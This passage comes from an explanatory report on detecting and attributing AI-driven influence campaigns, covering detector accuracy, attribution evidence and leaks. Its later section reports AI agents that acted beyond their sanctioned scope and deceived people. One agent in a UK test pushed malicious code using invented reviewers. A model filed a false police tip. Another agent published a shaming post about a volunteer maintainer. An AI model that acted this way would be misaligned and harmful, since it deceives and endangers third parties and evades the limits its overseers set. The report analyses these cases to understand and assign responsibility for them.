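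The data came from 195 channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day and either one or four that promoted an invented story. An AI model wrote both kinds. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that a fake channel scores higher than an honest one.

| What the detector compares | Favourable conditions | Harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
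| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 when each channel rewords the story |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No useful signal when posts have no links |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 when posts are hours apart |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague claims |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 for vague claims once a day |

Comparing the meaning of posts found every campaign with four promotional posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. This supports the argument that a common message is hard to hide.

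Quiet campaigns were much harder to find than their AUROC suggests. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. The scoring formula helps explain why. If every promotional post matches one in another fake channel, and nothing else matches, two loud channels score 4/14, or 0.29. The detector adds a channel's five highest scores, which gives a total of 1.43. With one promotional post a day, the total falls to 0.45. In a calm week, the median total for real channels was 0.14, but one in ten reached 0.44, about the same as a channel in the quiet campaign.

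Posting less often also gives each channel less chance to influence anyone. An operator could make up the volume with more channels, but these would form a larger cluster, and each would need an account and an internet connection. Separate infrastructure costs more than varying text and timing. The Malaysian operation took on some of this expense by regularly renewing its accounts' internet addresses and letting new accounts appear normal before using them. Operators who fund many accounts from one budget have a reason to reuse suppliers and software, and investigators can look for both.

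Recent campaigns suggest that agents still leave usable traces. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a New York Times investigation, described hundreds of agents that opened fake accounts and ran every stage of their campaigns. The agents ran on freely available Chinese models, so no model provider could shut them down. US officials and security researchers still traced campaigns to the Iranian and Chinese states and to two Israeli companies. Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans. Meta removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts from what appears to be the same operation, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

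IntelEye, an Israeli company, said it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post. Its agents posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. The company said this was defensive research and that it did not run influence campaigns. Creation dates are less useful for detecting accounts that were bought, and shared opinions are less useful when the accounts post on both sides. A platform may still notice that hundreds of old accounts changed hands and began behaving differently at about the same time.

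The people who described these campaigns to the Times called them crude, so the campaigns' discovery is weak evidence about more careful operations. Nobody knows how many of those have gone unnoticed.

### When honest groups look coordinated

People in genuine movements also share goals, slogans and schedules. Nurses who go on strike may open accounts in the same week, post at the start of the same march and copy text from their union. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots activity often comes in bursts and is hard to distinguish from a swarm of AI agents. Attackers could also train agents to imitate the statistical patterns of grassroots activity, and platforms would then have to either miss more campaigns or flag more genuine users.

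Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that catching 80% of the fake channels meant wrongly flagging at most 0.3% of honest channels for the loud campaigns, but 16.6% for the hardest quiet campaign. At that higher rate, a platform with ten fake channels and about 200 honest ones would catch eight fakes and wrongly flag about 33 honest channels, so about four in five flagged channels would be honest.

The mistakes also fell unevenly across political groups. In the quiet campaign, comparing meaning flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. During the war between Iran and Israel, comparing wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). With so few channels, the exact rates are uncertain. Channels that relayed the same news agencies or repeated allied outlets were most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

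These results suggest that studying behaviour may not keep platforms out of political arguments. The detector that held up best when posts were reworded compares their meaning. It doesn't judge whether posts are true, but using it can still remove far more accounts from one political community than another. A platform would need to measure its errors separately for each community and look for other evidence, such as shared logins, before treating similar opinions as proof of a common operator.

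The problem may grow as more honest people write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which one AI model wrote the posts for every channel. The simulated honest channels scored about 40 times as high for similarity as real ones, and the detector that compared meaning had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on a type of campaign it had identified perfectly in real data. Real users write with different models and for different reasons, so their posts are unlikely to become that similar. But the result suggests that testing detectors on simulated swarms, as Schroeder and colleagues propose, can be misleading if the simulated honest accounts are unrealistic.

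A successful campaign can also lead a detector to flag innocent people who repeat its claims. In two runs of the simulation, 15 honest channels repeated the campaign's claims in their own posts, and most of them had been following a fake channel. When the researchers set the detector to catch 80% of the campaign, 11 of the roughly 65 honest channels it flagged had repeated the claims. On a real platform, such channels could belong to people who sincerely believe what they read. Closing their accounts would punish the targets of the manipulation, and the campaign's operator could cite the closures as evidence of censorship.

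## Tracing an operation to those behind it

Once investigators have shown that many accounts share an operator, they still have to find out who the operator is and whether somebody else is paying. AI has weakened several clues they used to rely on, but it has also created a new one, because operators now describe their work in detail to chatbots, and the companies that run the chatbots can examine those conversations.

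### Four levels of attribution

An investigator may trace a message to the AI model that wrote it, the account that sent it, the operator who controls the account, or the sponsor who wanted the work done. Each requires different evidence. Writing style can suggest a model, and login records can identify an account. Naming an operator may require a company register or a confession, and naming a sponsor usually requires bank records, contracts or an insider.

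Success at one level therefore doesn't guarantee success at the next. In each of the cases below, Anthropic knew the model and the account because the operators were using Claude, but its success at tracing them further varied widely.

| Operation | Operator | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 invented news sites (GTG-54002) | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Unknown customers |
| About 1,000 fake accounts in Malaysian politics | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | Not established |
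| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One person in Gaibandha District | No proof that the party it favoured was involved |
| Batches of 50 tweets on Kenyan politics | Unidentified | Unidentified, plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One person, not named | Officials of the United Arab Emirates |

In the last case, Anthropic reported the sponsor without naming the operator. A file of standing instructions listed senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work, and Anthropic linked the campaign to the government with high confidence.

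An account can also point to the wrong person. In one series of computer break-ins, the attackers stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so anyone who looked only at the name on the account would have blamed the victim.

### Recognising which model wrote a text

Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat systems had written a text. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A simpler classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 85.5%. Formatting marks alone, such as those for headings and lists, gave 73.1% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the words of each text, accuracy was still 88.9%, so much of the signal lies in which words a model tends to use.

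Those results are hard to reproduce on the messages that matter here. A short social media post has no headings or lists, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that the 97% classifiers need long texts. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites earlier tests in which accuracy fell for models the software had never seen, and others in which accuracy did not carry over reliably between languages. According to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), the operator's instructions and the settings that control word choice also affect the result. A classifier trained on five models will name one of those five even if a sixth wrote the text.

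Investigators who can question a suspected agent can use a better method, LLMmap, which distinguishes 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy from their answers to eight specially written prompts. It only works if the agent answers all eight, which an account built to promote a politician may not do.

Knowing which model wrote a text would rarely identify the person behind it. If five models are equally popular, naming the right one reduces a million possible users to 200,000. The main benefit is that investigators learn which company to ask for records, though it will sometimes be the wrong one. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as theirs, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Text that Claude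 wrote may therefore come from someone who has never had an Anthropic account.

### Language, working hours and skill

Clumsy English used to reveal that a campaign was foreign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian speaker had written their comments. The comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. But the institute's website, which OpenAI's models had not written, called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so somebody had probably put a Slavic text through translation software.

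The users also wrote their instructions in Russian, a clue that OpenAI could see but readers of the finished comments could not. However, the language operators use is weak evidence of whom they work for. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operators who wrote in Persian, some for Iranian state institutions and others for the MEK, an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government.

Investigators also compare the times of posts with office hours and holidays in different countries. Software that posts on a schedule makes this much less useful. The operator in Bangladesh, for example, queued videos at least a month ahead. But people still have to write and revise an agent's instructions, and a model provider can see when they do.

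Skill has probably lost the most value as a clue to who is behind an operation. CyberScoop explains that investigators used to attribute crude break-ins to amateurs or petty criminals and advanced ones to states. Anthropic found that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal. Its cases included undergraduates in China whose AI agents found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in a month, and a lone activist who attacked European political parties with stolen access keys. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they show what small groups can now do but not how many do it.

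### When a clue becomes cheap to imitate

Bayes' theorem shows how much such a change matters. In a hypothetical example, states carry out one in five break-ins, and an investigator is examining a break-in that required great skill.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| State break-ins that look skilled | 80% | 80% |
| Other break-ins that look skilled | 4% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.3 |
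| Chance that a skilled break-in came from a state | 83% | 25% |

The states behave as they did before, but skill loses its value as evidence because everyone else can now buy it. Crude work also becomes less informative. It used to cut the odds that a state was responsible to about a fifth of what they had been, and now it only halves them.

A false flag has the same effect, but it is deliberate. The malware that disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that one of these traces did not match the rest of the program, so somebody had forged it. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

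The possibility of forgery puts a ceiling on what a clue can prove. If a share f of innocent suspects' real culprits — that is, of operators other than the one under suspicion — would plant a clue, then

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / f

If other operators would leave a clue at least a share f of the time, finding it can multiply the odds that the suspected group is responsible by at most 1/f, since that group can leave it at most 100% of the time. For example, if one in ten other operators would plant Russian phrases, finding them can multiply the odds that the operator is Russian by at most ten.

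Collecting more clues of the same kind may not help. Suppose that language, working hours and choice of target have likelihood ratios of 5, 4 and 3. If they are independent, they multiply the odds by 60, which would raise a 20% suspicion to 94%. But someone who forges one clue will probably forge the others to match. If one in ten other operators would plant all three, the combined ratio is at most 10, and the suspicion can't rise above 71%. An AI agent can keep up a false accent, timetable and set of opinions for months with fewer slips than a tired employee.

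The best evidence is something an impostor could not access, such as another company's records, or would find expensive to fake, such as years of salary payments.

### Infrastructure and payments

Every website needs a domain name and a server, and somebody has to register the domain and pay for both. AI makes them easier to replace. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used AI workflows to choose and register domains and set up the servers that sent its deceptive emails. An investigator who identifies one server may find that the group has already moved to another.

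Internet addresses are also weak evidence of location. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so users there connect through VPNs, which make them appear to be somewhere else. But an operator who hides their location from one company may still reveal it to another. For example, "Ervin B. Hoskins" was an invented journalist whose biography called him an American freelance writer. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), public transparency information on his social media accounts showed activity from Iran.

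Using commercial AI can leave a payment trail. INPACT (2026), the organisation behind All Eyes on Wagner, obtained two invoices for ChatGPT and Claude that carried a Western name and the address of a flat in central Madrid. INPACT tied the invoices to a leading figure in Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group. The invoices connect a person to two subscriptions but don't show what he wrote with them or who reimbursed him.

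### What operators tell their chatbots

Anthropic grouped three Iranian accounts together as GTG-34001. The users took care to conceal themselves, registering with foreign phone numbers and connecting through VPNs, but they repeatedly told Claude their cities, employers and jobs.

One user worked on plans for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of a government ministry. Another was part of a "cognitive warfare" command room in a Mashhad seminary, under the province's Islamic Propaganda Office. Anthropic linked the third account to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users aimed to make state messages look like the opinions of independent people, and one described the role of Iran's cultural attachés as "not to be the narrator, but the director".

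The operators may have been so open because they were using Claude for office work. Someone who wants a plan for a ministry, with the right headings and the ministry's footer, has to tell Claude who it is for, but an operator posting on X doesn't have to tell X any of this.

What users type still doesn't prove who they are. A rival could open an account, claim to work for an Iranian ministry and request propaganda. Anthropic compared the conversations with document footers, account data and public information about the people involved. A false flag would have had to match all of these, which is much harder than lying about an employer.

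Operators also use chatbots to write reports for their managers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports. The reports revealed how the operators were trying to avoid exposure. Such reports can show a chain of command that public posts would not, but employees write them to impress their superiors and may exaggerate.

### The invented journalists and the research centre

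In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, OpenAI traced one campaign to Iran and one to Russia, but it did not establish which organisation was responsible for either.

The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles, mostly about the conflict between the US and Iran. The operators asked ChatGPT to check drafts against a publication's submission rules, revise the drafts and write the email to the editor. They worked mainly in Persian and connected through VPNs. One of the names, "Michael Harrison", had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). OpenAI did not identify the people or organisations behind the campaign, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

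The Russian campaign, which OpenAI called Dark Clark, controlled the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Under the false name Mia Clark, the operators hired and paid local researchers, who produced much of the center's published work. OpenAI thinks these researchers did not know they were working for Russians. Interviewing them would have led an investigator only to Mia Clark.

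Several clues connected Dark Clark to Politology. Dark Clark's operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about the network and claimed credit for work that others had already linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But OpenAI found that some of their reports exaggerated successes or took credit for events in which the operators had played no part (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*), so they may also have falsely claimed Politology's work. OpenAI reported the connection as a possibility and did not attribute the campaign to the network.

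### Leaks and tips

The strongest public evidence about Politology's sponsor came from a leak. An anonymous source sent the editor of *The Continent*, an African newspaper, 76 internal documents with 1,431 pages of plans, staff biographies, campaign reports and accounts, according to Forbidden Stories, which helped investigate them. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) reported that a draft strategy for Africa contained repeated promises of help from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic lacked this kind of evidence about the French agency's customers.

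AI makes leaks harder to trust because it makes documents easier to forge. The Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, some of which circulated online. A single damaging memo deserves much more suspicion than a leak of 1,431 pages, because a forger would find it harder to make that many pages agree with each other and with payments, journeys and events that outsiders can check.

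Operators also learn from leaks. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) describes a second set of documents, in which Politology's security staff respond to the leak of the first. They told employees to remove names and other identifying details from anything they gave an AI model, to delete sensitive sessions immediately, and to enter no confidential data. The network also decided to run models on its own hardware. If others do the same, providers will no longer see the kind of conversations that exposed the Iranian accounts.

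The security staff also tried to work out who was behind the investigations. They concluded that it must be Ukrainian, French or US intelligence, apparently because there were so many investigations. However, journalists sharing one set of leaked documents would also produce many at once.

Tips are less affected by AI. A tip from OpenAI about a returning operator on its platform led Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign. A tip may also be a false flag, so the company that receives it has to find its own evidence.

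### Two faked voices

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID was false, but phone companies record where each call enters their network, so investigators could trace the calls back from one company to the next. About two weeks later, the state's attorney general named a Texas company, Life Corporation, as the source.

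The phone records did not show who had ordered the calls. Later in February, a magician told NBC News that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him to make the recording. Kramer admitted organising the calls and said he had acted alone. He had worked for one of Biden's opponents, whose campaign denied any involvement.

In June 2025, someone used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, on the messaging service Signal. The impersonator contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voice messages for at least two of them. The State Department warned its diplomats in July but could not say who was responsible.

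The New Hampshire calls were easier to trace than the Signal messages because they passed through companies that keep records, and because two people later talked. The quality of the imitation had little to do with it. Signal lets users choose their own display names, encrypts their messages and keeps almost no information about them. Investigators can still work from the phone number used to register an account, but an impersonator can obtain one under a false name.

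### How a claim loses its origin

Attribution is also harder when several publishers repeat a claim before most people see it, because each one replaces the previous publisher's name with its own. Anthropic found that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had used Claude to prepare stories that appeared across a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets. A reader who checked a second outlet in the network would find the same story and might take it as confirmation. In one Russian state media operation, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings.

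Honest publishers can do this without knowing. A column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher trusted PeaceVoice and did not check the author, and PeaceVoice did not know he was invented. Mina adds that the arguments in such articles could be legitimate. Fact-checking would then miss the deception, which was about who wrote them.

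In Peru, the Dark Clark operators went further and created real events to report. They posed as education officials and told schools to hold lessons about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators' own reports, some schools obeyed and sent photographs. OpenAI confirmed that the media published articles about the events, and one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. A reporter who phoned a school could have confirmed that the lesson took place without learning of the Russian involvement.

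Chatbots have become another step in tracing an operation. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared of a man posing as a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, and falsely accusing him of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it within a day, before X suspended the account. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real man whose name the video used said he was not the person in it.

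The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users, according to tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims. Jessica Brandt describes the tests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Brandt blames a "data void", the period before any reliable source has answered a false claim online. A user who asked a chatbot during that period got the accusation in the chatbot's words, with no sign of the account that had posted it.

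Asking the chatbot to examine the video would probably not have helped. Most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

Researchers at the network analysis company Graphika and elsewhere connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. The group had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 2024. That resemblance alone would be weak evidence, because anyone who had read about the Walz video could copy the idea. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) appropriately describes the Talarico material and similar videos about another candidate only as "believed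 to be linked to Russia". Brandt notes that the group may have benefited from the chatbots by accident, so the chatbots' answers don't show that the group was targeting them.

### Influence as a service

A sponsor can distance itself further from the messages by hiring a company. The company's staff run the accounts and its name appears on the invoices, so the sponsor can deny any connection if investigators expose the company. Anthropic found two operations in which a working advertising or marketing firm did this work alongside its ordinary business. The Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, to promote political messages and retail brands.

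The content of a hired campaign is limited evidence of who sponsored it. GTG-54002 published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, about 3.6% of its known output, and they typically supported the Congolese government. Many of the network's early followers were fake accounts with Congolese identities. But a mining company, a private supporter or a friendly government might have paid for the same articles, and Anthropic found no evidence that any government had directed them. The rest of the output might have served other customers or helped to hide this one.

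Asking who benefits from an operation can also lead investigators to someone who never requested it. The fake news in Bangladesh favoured the Awami League, but a supporter could have produced it without any contact with the party. An opponent could even commission crude propaganda that favours a party, so that its exposure embarrasses the party.

Exposing a hired company may not put it out of business. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that returned after OpenAI exposed it a year earlier. The operation also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. To find such a company's customers, investigators would need its contracts, its bank records or information from its staff, which police and courts can demand but model providers can't.

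### How much proof is enough

Banning an account requires only evidence that its user broke the rules. A public accusation requires more, and a criminal conviction more still. Kramer admitted organising the New Hampshire calls, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, fined him $6 million. In June 2025, however, a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His admission established who was behind the calls, but the jury still had to decide whether his actions were crimes under state law.

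Companies express their certainty in words that readers can easily misjudge. OpenAI wrote that the Burke Institute accounts "very likely" came from Russia. US intelligence agencies use that phrase for a probability of 80–95%, but OpenAI may use it differently. Anthropic linked a campaign to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria to the Chinese government, but had low confidence in its view that the operator was a contractor and not a state agency. OpenAI found that accounts in two Chinese operations had posted the same images, and called this insufficient to establish a connection. Shared images are weak evidence of a connection because anyone can repost them.

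The Burke Institute rejected the accusation and insisted it was a legitimate think tank. Outsiders could test part of OpenAI's case. Fortune (2026) found that the institute had listed dead scholars among its experts, along with a living author who had not known the site was using her name. Archived copies of the website showed no published material before October 2025. OpenAI had found that 34 of 36 sampled articles came from elsewhere on the internet, which anyone could check with a search engine.

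These facts suggest that the institute was deceptive, but they don't show that Russians were involved. The evidence for Russian involvement is mainly OpenAI's account records and the Russian prompts, which OpenAI did not publish in full. OpenAI also said it could not determine how the operators were connected to several real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

Brandt argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI companies should publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies do, to give journalists, researchers and other companies leads to follow. Arguably, AI companies should also publish more of the underlying evidence, because a provider that investigates its own customers both supplies the evidence and judges it, and may have commercial interests in the outcome. In the report that describes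 these operations, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese AI companies, some of them its competitors, of copying its models.

Providers have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Prompts may contain private information about victims and bystanders, and a mistaken accusation is hard to undo. Detailed evidence can also show operators which mistakes to avoid, and Politology's new rules on AI show that at least one network changes its habits after exposure. Publishing limited facts can still be useful. OpenAI did not name the outlets that had printed the invented journalists' work, but it published the bylines, and the *Washington Post* used one to work out how the column had reached the newspaper in Florida.

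When the evidence for an attribution isn't published in full, confirmation by someone with different evidence can partly make up for it. For the Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, Anthropic had the operator's conversations with Claude, and INPACT had its own evidence about who was involved. Their agreement is more convincing than either account alone, but Anthropic started looking because of INPACT's tip, so it is less convincing than if they had found the operation separately.

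## Attributing manipulation that no person ordered

An AI agent with a hard task and little supervision can begin deceiving people on its own, so investigators may know exactly who ran it and still find nobody who wanted the deception. This makes it less safe to assume, as most investigators can, that the operator of a deceptive account meant to deceive. Deception that nobody ordered occurred in a British government test in July 2026 and, in a milder form, when one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It probably also occurred in February 2026, when an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer.

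### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what new AI models can do. In July 2026 it was comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that an agent must attack to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions on the real internet in ten of 122 runs across seven models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
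|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five, but that rate is a poor guide to other settings. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

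The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. It had not told them to avoid social engineering. In some runs it also gave them the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible unless they went beyond its intended scope. Agents misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions too, so that mistake explains only part of the misbehavior.

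In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 came across an open-source project called myNetwork. The agent wrongly connected the project with its target because the developer's email address used a domain name that also appeared in the test system's records, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, though AISI had not asked for any deception.

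The agent's behaviour meets Carroll and colleagues' test for intent, because when one tactic for getting the code approved stopped working, it switched to another. After someone publicly challenged the code, a second invented user appeared and vouched for it. The agent also emailed the maintainer to get the same code approved.

### Who noticed the attack

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, saw from the code that the proposed change would install malware and warned the maintainer. The two invented users disputed this, and Demir told Reuters that their replies made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that he was right. The maintainer closed the request.

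Demir helped to stop the attack without realising that he was arguing with an AI agent. He also did not know whether the two users were really one, or who was behind them. The false second opinion had some effect on him even though he had the evidence in front of him.

| Observer | Sign | What the observer could tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Demir | Malicious code in the proposed change | The change was dangerous |
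| GitHub, the site that hosts the project | Malicious projects posted by an agent's account | The account was breaking the rules, so GitHub suspended it |
| AISI | Unusual data transfers from a test system | One of its own tests might be out of control |

General security monitoring alerted AISI on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began. AISI had no system for watching these agents as they worked. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious proposal, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Over the following days they searched all 122 runs with software and by hand.

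That review made attribution possible. AISI had the logs, so it could match a GitHub account to the run that created it and read what the agent was doing at the time. Demir and the maintainer had only usernames. An outside investigator without the logs would probably have looked for a human criminal, because such a criminal would use invented reviewers and malicious code.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

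A week before the British incident, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in and submitted its tip form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and added a street name from the page.

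No such witness existed. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The name and contact fields were blank, so a detective who read it would have had nobody to call.

The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that Anthropic found the tip in a review of old test transcripts, which began in July with cybersecurity tests and covered "lower-risk" ones last. Anthropic stopped the test on the day it found the tip, and said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete.

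ABC News reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but had not barred it from submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. If so, the tip is not manipulation under any definition that requires intent, although it could have misled a detective as much as a deliberate lie. Even a clearer instruction might not have stopped the model. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to stop before the final step of a form, but Claude submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

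The company's general explanation also fits the tip poorly. It describes most of the incidents it reported as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, but no restriction prevented the model from using the police form.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of these incidents minimal. In Philadelphia, the minimal impact was partly luck, because the spam filter was not built to recognise invented witnesses. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that, after Anthropic briefed the White House, US officials said AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models.

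### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires each proposed change to involve a human who understands it. In February 2026, Shambaugh closed a proposal from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent researched his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code and says it presented invented details as facts.

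Here the post's author was obviously an AI, since the post complained about the treatment of AI agents, but nobody could say who ran it. As Willison (2026) noted at the time, the agent appeared to use OpenClaw, free software that runs agents on a personal computer and that anyone can install without proving their identity. Shambaugh thought it impossible in practice to find out whose computer the agent was running on, so he asked its owner to get in touch. The operator seems to have admitted running it, since a later post by Shambaugh is titled *The Operator Came Forward*.

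Identifying the operator does not show who decided on the attack. Shambaugh thought it likely that no human had told the agent to write the post, because people often leave OpenClaw agents running unattended for days. But an operator who had ordered the post would have good reason to blame the agent. If operators would say "it acted on its own" whether or not they had ordered the attack, that statement is not evidence either way.

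### Cause, blame and legal liability

Causal, moral and legal responsibility usually fall on the same person when someone has planned a fraud, but they need to be attributed separately when no person ordered the manipulation.

Causal attribution identifies whose actions brought an event about. A common method is to ask whether the event would have happened without a particular action. The agent in the British test could not have reached the maintainer without open internet access. Mythos 5 would not exist without Anthropic's training, and GitHub supplied the accounts. This method identifies several causes but does not rank them.

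Moral attribution means deciding who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew and could have done differently. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It thereby admits to insufficient care, a lesser fault than wanting to deceive someone.

AISI says the extent and severity of the behaviour surprised it, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Both views are reasonable because they concern different predictions. It was easier to foresee that an agent trained to break into computers might attack the wrong one than that it would invent a reviewer to win an argument with a student.

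It is doubtful whether the model itself deserves blame, because people normally deserve blame for deceiving someone only if they understood that the person was real. In its written reasoning, the agent sometimes described its surroundings as the real world and sometimes as part of the test, and AISI has not established which belief it acted on. Blaming the model would also do little for a victim, because the model has no money to pay compensation and its developer decides whether to change it.

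Legal attribution determines whom a court can punish or order to pay. Crimes such as fraud generally require a person who intended to deceive, so if no person ordered a deception, there may be no one to convict. Civil claims often require only carelessness, and sometimes not even that. For example, an employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's mistake without having done anything wrong.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fairly be blamed for behaviour that nobody could predict or control. One objection is that people who release an unpredictable agent have chosen to take that risk and can deserve blame for that choice. But the blame would be for recklessness or carelessness, which is usually less serious than deliberate deception.

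### One case in three variants

Suppose a software company uses an agent to get a fix accepted by an open-source project. A developer made the agent's model, an outside evaluator tested it before release, and a code-hosting site provided the accounts. The agent invents a second user who praises the fix. The maintainer accepts the fix, which causes $50,000 of damage to the project's users.

In the ordered variant, the company told the agent to invent supporters. In the foreseeable variant, it told the agent to get the repair accepted by Friday whatever it took, although the evaluator had reported that the model invented identities in one out of five hard tasks. In the unforeseeable variant, the company told the agent to submit the repair once and accept a refusal, and thousands of similar tests had found no deception.

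| Candidate | Ordered | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the software company) | To blame for the deception and liable for the damage | To blame for carelessness and probably liable | Little or no blame; liable only if the law does not require fault |
| Developer | To blame only if it ignored clear signs of misuse | Shares the blame if it knew of the problem and neither fixed it nor warned customers | Little or no blame; possibly liable if the model counts as a defective product |
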